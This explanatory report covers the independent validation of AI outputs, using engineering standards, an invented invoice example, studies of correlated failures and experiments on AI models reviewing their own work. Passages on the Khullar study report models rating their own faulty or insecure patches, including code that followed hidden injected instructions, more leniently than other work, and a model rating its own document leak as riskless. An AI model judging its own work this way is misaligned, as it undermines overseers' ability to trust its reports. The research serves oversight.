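# Independent validation of AI outputs: specifications, raw evidence and reviewers with the power to object

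## What is independent validation of an AI output, and why is the generator's own check not enough?

Independent validation of an AI output is a check of that output by a person or system that took no part in making it, using requirements and evidence that the maker did not supply. The practice is older than AI. Engineers test software that other engineers wrote, and auditors examine accounts that a company's own staff prepared. AI systems now write code, reports, proofs and analyses, and somebody has to decide which of these to rely on. The easiest option is to ask the system that did the work to check it. That check has some value, but a clean result is much weaker evidence than it appears.

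In this report, the generator is the AI system, or the person and AI together, that produced the work. The output is the finished work under review. The reviewer judges the output and may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, such as a test suite that rejects faulty code.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though people often use the words interchangeably. The standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2024) covers both. Verification checks whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs, which includes checking whether the requirements were right. A program that sorts customers by surname, as requested, passes verification but fails validation if the sales team needed them sorted by region.

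The IEEE standard has a stricter definition for independent checking, which requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, part of a Malaysian government handbook, reproduces this definition. A developer's review of its own product does not qualify, however careful, and neither does an AI system's second reading of its own memo.

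A reviewer can add three things that the generator's own check lacks. The first is a governing specification, which states what the output must satisfy, has authority over the generator, and was not derived from the output. The second is raw evidence, meaning original records, measurements or outcomes that the generator has not selected, summarised or rewritten. The third is a test of the contrary case, the hypothesis that the output is wrong, stated precisely enough to check. This test requires an empowered reviewer, one with the skill, access, time and authority to block or change the output. Having one of these does not make up for missing another, as an invented example shows.

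### A memo about late invoices

A company asks an AI system how often it paid its suppliers late in the summer quarter, and whether the approval policy its northern office adopted on 1 July has helped. The AI gets an export from the payment system and writes a memo. It reports that the company paid 4% of invoices late, down from 8% in the spring, and attributes the drop to the new policy. The finance director will use the memo to decide whether the southern office should adopt the policy too.

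The 4% comes from 40 late payments among 1,000. The AI counted a payment as late if it went out more than 30 days after the company approved the invoice. Under the supplier contracts, the 30 days start when the invoice arrives, and approval often takes a week or two. The export has a column for each date, but only the contracts specify which date counts. By their definition, 90 of the 1,000 payments were late, or 9%.

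The export was also incomplete. Staff had paid another 200 invoices by hand, outside the payment system, so they appear only in the ledger. Many were disputed bills, which tend to take longer to pay, and 60 were late under the contract. The true total is therefore 150 late invoices out of 1,200, or 12.5%, about three times the figure the director read.

| Definition of "late" | Records used | Late payments | Share |
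|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | Export | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| The AI's | Full ledger | 60 of 1,200 | 5% |
| The contract's | Export | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |
| The contract's | Full ledger | 150 of 1,200 | 12.5% |

The 5% row is the most likely to mislead. A reviewer who got the ledger but never opened the contract would find 5% where the memo has 4%, and would probably approve the memo's figure as close enough.

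Neither correction refutes the claim about the policy. The recalculated spring figure is 300 late payments out of 1,200, or 25%, so the share did halve. To find the fault, someone has to suppose that the policy did nothing and ask what else would then be true. If the policy had caused the drop, late payments should have fallen further in the north, which adopted it, than in the south, which did not. Each office had 600 invoices a quarter, and late payments fell from 150 to 75 in both. The accounts team that serves both offices was two clerks short in the spring and back to full strength in July, which would explain the fall in both places. This does not quite prove the policy useless, since the southern staff may have picked up northern habits, but the memo would give the director no good reason to extend it.

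Suppose the director had instead asked the AI to check its work. It recounts the late payments, divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 4% again. Every step is sound given its definition and data. But it has checked the memo against its own interpretation of the request, so repeating the count would give the same result.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a general reason for this. They write about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the argument carries over. Let *o* stand for everything in the available records and *z* for the hidden fact that somebody wants to know. Any rule *q* that connects records to hidden facts yields a complete account of both:

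p_q(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

Every such account gives the same p(o) when summed over the possible values of *z*. The accounts therefore all fit the records perfectly, though they can disagree completely about *z*. No procedure that uses only those records can be sure of picking the true account, and more records of the same kind do not help. A justified restriction on *q* or a new kind of evidence does help. In the invoice case, the contract is the restriction and the ledger is the new evidence.

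The credit given to the policy is a standard case of confounding, where a cause that the analyst left out moves together with the one under study. Mukundan and colleagues set out the usual formula for the damage. If an outcome Y depends on X₁ with strength β₁ and on X₂ with strength β₂, and the analyst leaves out X₂, then the measured effect b₁ of X₁ is off by

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

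Let Y be whether a payment is late, X₁ whether the policy is in force, and X₂ whether the accounts team is at full strength. In the northern office, the policy took effect in the same month that the team reached full strength, so the covariance of X₁ and X₂ divided by the variance of X₁ equals 1, and b₁ = β₁ + β₂. The measured drop of 12.5 percentage points is therefore the sum of the two effects, which cannot be separated using northern data alone. In the southern office only the staffing changed, and the share of late payments also fell by 12.5 points. If staffing had the same effect in both offices, β₂ accounts for the whole drop and β₁ is zero. The calculation is easy with the southern data, but a generator that has already attributed the drop to the policy has little reason to check them.

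### How much a pass is worth

The generator's own check does catch some mistakes. How much confidence a pass from it deserves is a matter of arithmetic.

If a generator gets 80% of its outputs right and a reviewer passes 95% of the right ones, then out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are right and the reviewer passes 760 of them. The reviewer also passes some of the 200 wrong outputs, and the share passed is called the false acceptance rate. If that rate is 60%, 120 wrong outputs pass, so 760 of the 880 passed outputs are right, or 86%. Without review, 80% would be right, so the review raises the share by about six points. If the false acceptance rate is 20%, only 40 wrong outputs pass, and 760 of the 800 passed outputs are right, or 95%.

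In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that are right, *s* the share of right outputs that pass and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

P(right, given a pass) = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

The same result is easier to see in odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by s/f. The lax reviewer multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which gives 6.3 to 1. The strict reviewer multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which gives 19 to 1. A reviewer who passes 95% of everything, right or wrong, almost never holds up good work but multiplies the odds by exactly 1, so the pass carries no information.

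Nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering *f*. If the lax reviewer stopped rejecting right outputs, so that *s* rose from 95% to 100%, confidence in a passed output would rise only from 86% to 87%. A pass is also less reliable when the generator is right less often. On harder work, where people most want a check and the generator is right only half the time, a pass from the lax reviewer leaves a 61% chance that the output is right, and a pass from the strict one leaves an 83% chance.

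Even a careful reviewer can have a false acceptance rate of 60%. Suppose that 80 of the 200 wrong outputs contain arithmetic slips, and that the other 120 have faults like the invoice memo's wrong definition, missing records and mistaken cause. A generator that recalculates everything perfectly catches all 80 slips but accepts the other 120 outputs, so its false acceptance rate is 60%. Repeating the check doesn't help, because recalculation cannot detect the faults that remain. Models also tend to rate their own work too highly, which pushes the rate higher still.

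### Self-rating at Anthropic

Anthropic's measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs relies on this kind of check. The company, which develops the Claude models, introduced this R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, explains that at AL4 the AI does most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company's own models made the ratings, using internal records that included Slack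 messages.

Claude did the work, Anthropic's models judged how much of it Claude had led, and Anthropic chose the records and published the result. Unlike the invoice memo, the ratings used a definition from outside the company, but the evidence was Anthropic's own. The company's announcement includes no separate test of whether the ratings run high or low. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties, along with the lack of standard methods.

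The 26% figure could still be right. Self-rating shows how much the figure was checked, but not whether it is too high or too low. A model might take credit for work that a person steered, or miss work that Claude did and nobody recorded. The rise from under 1% in February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself, because a constant bias would distort both months similarly and could hardly produce the whole increase. That holds only if the same rater applied the same scale to similar records both times. If staff moved more of their work into tools that log what Claude does, part of the rise could come from the change in records.

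Even if the 26% figure is accurate, using it as a measure of speed would need separate validation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who leads tasks, and a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks without getting much faster if those tasks weren't what slowed it down.

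Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) take a harder line on self-evaluation in general, arguing in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products for the same reason that they cannot audit their own accounts. They work at Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations and stands to gain if readers agree. Their argument concerns credibility and does not establish that any given self-assessment is false. Their method suggests a way to test the index. They have human experts label a set of cases, fix those labels, and only then adjust the automated judge until it reproduces them. To apply this to Anthropic, outside engineers would rate a sample of tasks from the original records and compare their ratings with the models'.

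Throwing the figure out would leave little in its place, because evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Outside reviewers have found faults in such releases, though. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the AI R&D section of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also said the argument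 overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it automated research in full.

Anthropic says that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and that they will monitor metrics such as the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside assessment with a high degree of access, followed in November. It concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, so it does not confirm or correct the 26%. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of that evidence had more than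 one plausible interpretation.

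## What makes a reviewer independent of the process that produced the output?

A reviewer can be independent of the generator in one respect and tied to it in another. METR's assessors, for example, came from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided how much of their evidence the public could see. The ties that matter are those that could hide a mistake, and engineers who check safety-critical software have worked from a list of such ties for decades.

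### Technical, managerial and financial independence

An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE's standard explains what its three kinds of independence require (IEEE, 2005), and IEEE (2012) kept an annex on the subject. Technical independence is meant to catch subtle errors that people close to a solution overlook. It requires reviewers who took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, such as an expensive simulator, they test it first, because a fault in the tool could mask a fault in the software.

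Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the review, and its staff choose what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Otherwise the developers could steer them away from weak parts of the software or hold back a bad result. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review budget, so they cannot spend it on finishing the work if the project is in trouble.

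IEEE lists five common arrangements, most of which compromise on at least one requirement.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team reporting to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
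| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who did the work | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the developers' meetings and reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could cost lives.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a committee's report from the early 1990s, describes how NASA combined several arrangements for reviewing the Space Shuttle's flight software. Each contractor that developed software also ran an internal review team with its own line of management. NASA hired two more companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, which reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent and examined other parts only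 when the Shuttle programme called them pressing, so the programme had some say in what was reviewed. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not the programme, but the programme provided part of its funding for this work. Under NASA's current handbook, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance considers any proposal to adapt the requirement for independent review, which makes it harder for a project to exempt itself.

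### Independence from an AI generator

The engineering definition assumes that people who did not write the software will think about it differently from those who did. That assumption is weaker for AI, because a company could give a second session of the same model its own budget and reporting line and still get the same misreading. Technical independence from an AI generator therefore has to be broken down into independence of method, information, model and evidence.

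| Separation from the generator | Failure it prevents | In the invoice memo |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and money | Someone who wants the output approved puts pressure on the reviewer or cuts the review short | The northern office's manager does not choose who checks the policy |
| Method | The reviewer repeats a procedure that cannot detect the fault | The reviewer compares the two offices instead of recounting late payments |
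| Information | The generator's reasoning persuades the reviewer too early | The reviewer studies the figures before reading the case for the policy |
| Model | The same training and weights produce the same misreading | A person or another model might not start the 30 days at approval |
| Evidence | The generator's choice of records hides the fault | The reviewer opens the ledger as well as the export |

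*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a preprint on using AI to review AI work, distinguishes several kinds of independence. A reviewer has "context independence" if it cannot see the conversation that produced the output, and "model independence" if it is a different model, typically from another developer. It has "temporal independence" if it has no memory of earlier reviews of the same work, and "structural independence" if it is not subordinate to the generator. Song cautions that a different developer does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, and cites measurements in which models' errors correlate.

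Song also tests "information restriction", which gives the reviewer the output but withholds the original request and requirements as well as the generator's reasoning. A reviewer who had the invoice memo without the supplier contracts could judge whether the memo was consistent, but not whether its definition of "late" was right. It makes more sense to withhold only the generator's reasoning and let the reviewer see the governing specification.

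Even thorough separation does not ensure that two people make different mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on programmers in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, in the hope that they won't all go wrong together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that cost was a major obstacle. It adds that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. The benefit depends on how often versions fail together. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independently of each other, both fail on the same input only once in a million.

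In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, California, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to fix ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed.

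The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints by accident. Each student got fifteen sample inputs with the right answers for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Each program was tested on a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

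Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Every program produced 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

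Some pairs were far more alike than this average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together in a million inputs. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed, although their programmers studied on opposite sides of the country.

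Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

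### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and his former students criticized the experiment for years. They blamed the faults on a casual programming process and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of them. In their point-by-point response, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The figure was 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment with 18 programs, though they conceded that its inputs may have been harder.

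The critics also cited their own later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which they had found just one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics should have counted shared failures instead of identical faults, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for that. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

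Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the versions that fail agree. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system can report a problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has still failed. That reply is fair for an aircraft in flight but less convincing for the review of a memo, where two reviewers who disagree can hand the question to a third.

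NASA's replication is better evidence than either side's arguments. A NASA-led group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The four universities included Virginia, but also that of John Kelly, one of the critics, who worked on the study. All of these experiments used students and small programs, so they do not show how strong the effect would be among professionals working on large systems.

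Separate versions are still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of inputs, against 0.07% for single programs. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17, but would have cut them by about 600 if the programs had failed independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) took a similar view of the whole field. They concluded that diversity brings some gain, but that experts disagree about how much and nobody can assume independence when estimating it. The problem is worse for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

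### Hard cases are hard for everyone

When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what this implies. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If two programmers work entirely separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

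P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the variance of difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true. Programs will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors never met or copied each other's work.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the argument to the search for faults, so it also applies to reviewers. Suppose a batch of work contains 1,000 errors, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each of the 800 easy ones and a 60% chance of missing each of the 200 hard ones. On average, one reviewer misses 80 easy errors and 120 hard ones, or 20% of the total. Two such reviewers working separately both miss 8 easy errors and 72 hard ones, or 80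 in all, which is twice the 40 expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer catches most of the easy errors that the first one missed, so most of the remaining errors are hard.

### The chance that two reviewers both miss an error

Reviewers rarely know how difficulty varies, but they can measure how often they miss the same errors. Let q be each reviewer's miss rate, and let M₁ and M₂ equal 1 when the first and second reviewer miss an error and 0 when they catch it. Each has mean q and variance q(1 − q). Their covariance is P(both miss) − q². Error correlation, written ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance, so

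P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

In the batch of 1,000 errors, ρ is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. With q fixed at 20%, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If each error is a wrong output, q is the false acceptance rate. The strict reviewer passed 40 of 200 wrong outputs. Adding an independent second reviewer would be expected to reduce that number to 8, but if the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.4, about 21 would get through.

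Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe such a system, and the reason becomes clear with three or more reviewers. Suppose instead that about 6% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer misses 15% of the rest. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%, the correlation is still 0.25, and two reviewers still both miss 8%, so data on pairs alone cannot distinguish this case from the earlier example. But three reviewers all miss 6.2%, compared with 4.4% in the earlier example, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 6%.

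The formula also shows that two reviewers who use different methods can miss fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. For methods A and B, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, the difficulty of each error for each method. This covariance can be negative if the methods differ, but not if they are the same, because it is then a variance. Suppose that recalculation misses 5% of arithmetic errors and 35% of errors in definitions, that a comparison with the contracts misses 35% and 5%, and that the two kinds of error are equally common. Each method misses 20% of errors overall, but both miss only 1.75%, less than half the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had shown that separately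 written programs could in theory also fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice for programs, but more plausible for methods of finding faults, since a team can pick methods that are good at different things.

### When the reviewer shares the generator's mistake

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how correlated it is with the first. A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the generator has a higher miss rate q, even when it is the only reviewer.

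The two problems can occur separately. Two accountants with the same training might overlook the same things, though neither would misread a contract the way the AI did. The second accountant then adds little, and the remedy is a different second reviewer. A lone reviewer running on the generator's own model might accept the wrong definition of "late" because it would have chosen that definition too. The remedy there is a reviewer, specification or set of records that is independent of the generator.

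Something similar may happen in software testing. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suspected this was because the mistakes that come naturally to programmers also come naturally to the people who write the tests. They offered this as a reasonable guess and had not measured it.

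A reviewer that shares the generator's mistakes can also look better than it is when it is tested on other people's errors. Suppose a reviewing model misses 20% of those errors, and two sessions of it miss them independently. By the formula, both sessions will miss 4%. But suppose a quarter of the generator's errors come from misreadings that the reviewing model shares and always accepts. One session then misses that 25% plus 20% of the remaining 75%, or 40% of the generator's errors. Both sessions miss 25% plus 4% of the remaining 75%, or 28%, which is seven times the predicted figure. The formula still holds, but q and ρ have to be measured on the generator's own errors.

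### The cost of separation

A reviewer who knows little about the work may miss things that an insider would see at once. An outside auditor of the invoice memo might not think to ask about payments made by hand, which any clerk in the accounts team could mention. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Internal reviewers also have less to learn before they start. IEEE accepts internal review where nobody has specified the degree of independence and the staff's existing knowledge matters more than objectivity.

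The usual reply is that a reviewer can know the subject well without accepting the developers' view of it. The committee wanted reviewers who knew the system or had related experience, as long as they formed their own understanding of the problem. It noted that even in the classical arrangement, reviewers typically work closely with the developers. NASA says that new tools and perspectives revealed issues on the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had been involved. But this evidence comes from NASA's own independent review programme, and it does not show what the insiders would have found with the same tools and a second look.

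The committee warned that reviewers embedded with developers may unconsciously approve the group's faulty decisions. Reviewers can reduce that risk by setting their own criteria before consulting insiders. An auditor of the invoice memo, for example, could read the contracts and write down what counts as late before asking the accounts clerk which payments bypass the payment system. The auditor would then get the clerk's knowledge of the records without first absorbing the AI's definition of late.

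## How independent is an AI reviewer in a fresh session, from another developer, or on a panel?

The easiest way to separate an AI reviewer from the generator is to open a new conversation. A company can also bring in another developer's model, or ask several models to vote. Researchers have measured how much independence each step adds, and it is usually less than you would expect from the number of reviewers. A second model finds some errors that the first misses, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

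### Review in the same conversation

Early work studied models that checked themselves within the same conversation. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make it worse. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites this result as a reason to review outside the original conversation.

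Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked that ability to a preference for that writing. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that this preference need not be a fault, because a strong model may pick its own answers when they are better.

To rule that out, Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the output the same and changing only its place in the conversation. In one arrangement, the model wrote a piece of code and rated it in the same reply. In another, the code appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the user pasted the code into a new conversation, where nothing marked it as the model's own.

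The code came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and a reviewer who guesses scores 0.5.

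In a new conversation, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In these two cases, the model rated the faulty patch above the correct one in about 8 and 11 out of 100 pairs, compared with 1 in a new conversation. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty patches, which raise the false acceptance rate.

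In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code instructing the model to write something insecure, and kept only the cases in which it complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where it had written it as in a new one. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own doing. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

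Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. Its average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. These comparisons all took place in new conversations, so they do not show whether telling a model to judge the work as a stranger's would help in the conversation where it wrote the patch. But they suggest that a company gains little by hiding the author's name if the review stays in that conversation.

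The bias mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests a reviewing model on stock examples instead of its own work could therefore miss the problem. The bias did not appear for every model on every task. The tasks were also short, so its size in long working sessions is unknown. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the work into a new conversation is a relatively easy way to avoid the bias.

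### A fresh session

A fresh session with the same model removes the conversation but keeps the training and weights. Song tested how much this helps, using ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a problem that would show up in use, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission.

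Claude then reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions: in the conversation that had produced it, in a second review within that conversation, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the work.

Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a reviewer's findings that match a seeded error) and recall (the share of seeded errors that the reviewer finds). A reviewer therefore cannot score well by flagging everything or by reporting only one error it is sure of.

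The reviewer given only the work in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation. It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26).

Song originally reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, based on the first of the three runs, in which it led by 37.2% to 25.7%. In the second run it trailed by 25.0% to 28.6%. In the third, 92% of the error descriptions from the review in the original conversation appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded that run. The fresh session's advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.043) only if that run is included, so the case for a fresh session over a single self-review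 depends on records that nobody can verify.

Song's firmer result is that the fresh session beat a second review in the same conversation, which scored 21.7% (p = 0.004), though even this comparison is not entirely fair. For the second review, Claude was instructed to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before, which could have steered it away from errors it had already found. Claude also reviewed mostly in Korean in the original conversation and often in English in the fresh session.

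A difference in set-up could explain why Khullar and colleagues found a large benefit from a new conversation and Song found almost none. In Song's experiment, separate sessions had planted the errors, and the prompt presented the altered work in the user's message. If the reviews followed that prompt, Claude was reviewing errors it had not written in that conversation, so most of what triggers the bias was missing. The experiment would then understate the benefit of a new conversation for errors the generator made itself.

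A fresh session takes so little compute that it is worth using anyway. Song estimates that it reads about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while the conversation that produced the work often runs past 50,000. But more sessions do not catch every kind of error. Song used fresh sessions to check the paper. One found 15 errors, and a later one found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. The published first version still credited a cited paper with figures that do not appear in it. Song corrected this after checking every citation against its source.

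### A model from another developer

Song's later paper added three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed the same 30 pieces of work with and without the original request, which brought the total to 900 reviews. The table gives the F1 scores for reviewers in new sessions.

| Reviewer | Work and original request | Work only |
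|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the generator's model) | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but Song found no significant difference between it and the fresh Claude session. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude. A company that replaces a capable reviewer with a weak one for independence may therefore lose more than it gains.

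Withholding the request raised the scores of both Gemini models and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the work on its merits instead of checking it against a list of requirements. But Song did not test the differences for significance, and they depend on how one treats 14 reviews that crashed or returned unreadable output. If each counts as a review that found nothing, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain falls from 3.0 points to 0.9. The result also does not justify withholding a governing specification, because none of the five types of seeded error was a misreading of the request.

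Pairing a fresh Claude session with an outside model, GPT-5.4, caught more errors than pairing two fresh Claude sessions. In the first run, the Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 22.

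But the mixed pair may have beaten two Claude sessions mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude sessions combined. A fairer test of mixing models compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work where no review failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That gap of 4.1 percentage points could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3.

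The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the number of errors found from 85 to only 87.

The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. On the tutorials, every outside condition scored higher than every Claude condition, with GPT-5.4 at 42.1% and the fresh Claude session at 24.5%. On code, the fresh Claude session led, 40.7% to 37.2%, because it raised fewer false alarms. Song did not test these differences either. Outside models also have their own knowledge gaps, which caused about 9% of their false alarms by a keyword count. In most of these cases, the reviewer objected that features or tools connected with the generator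 did not exist.

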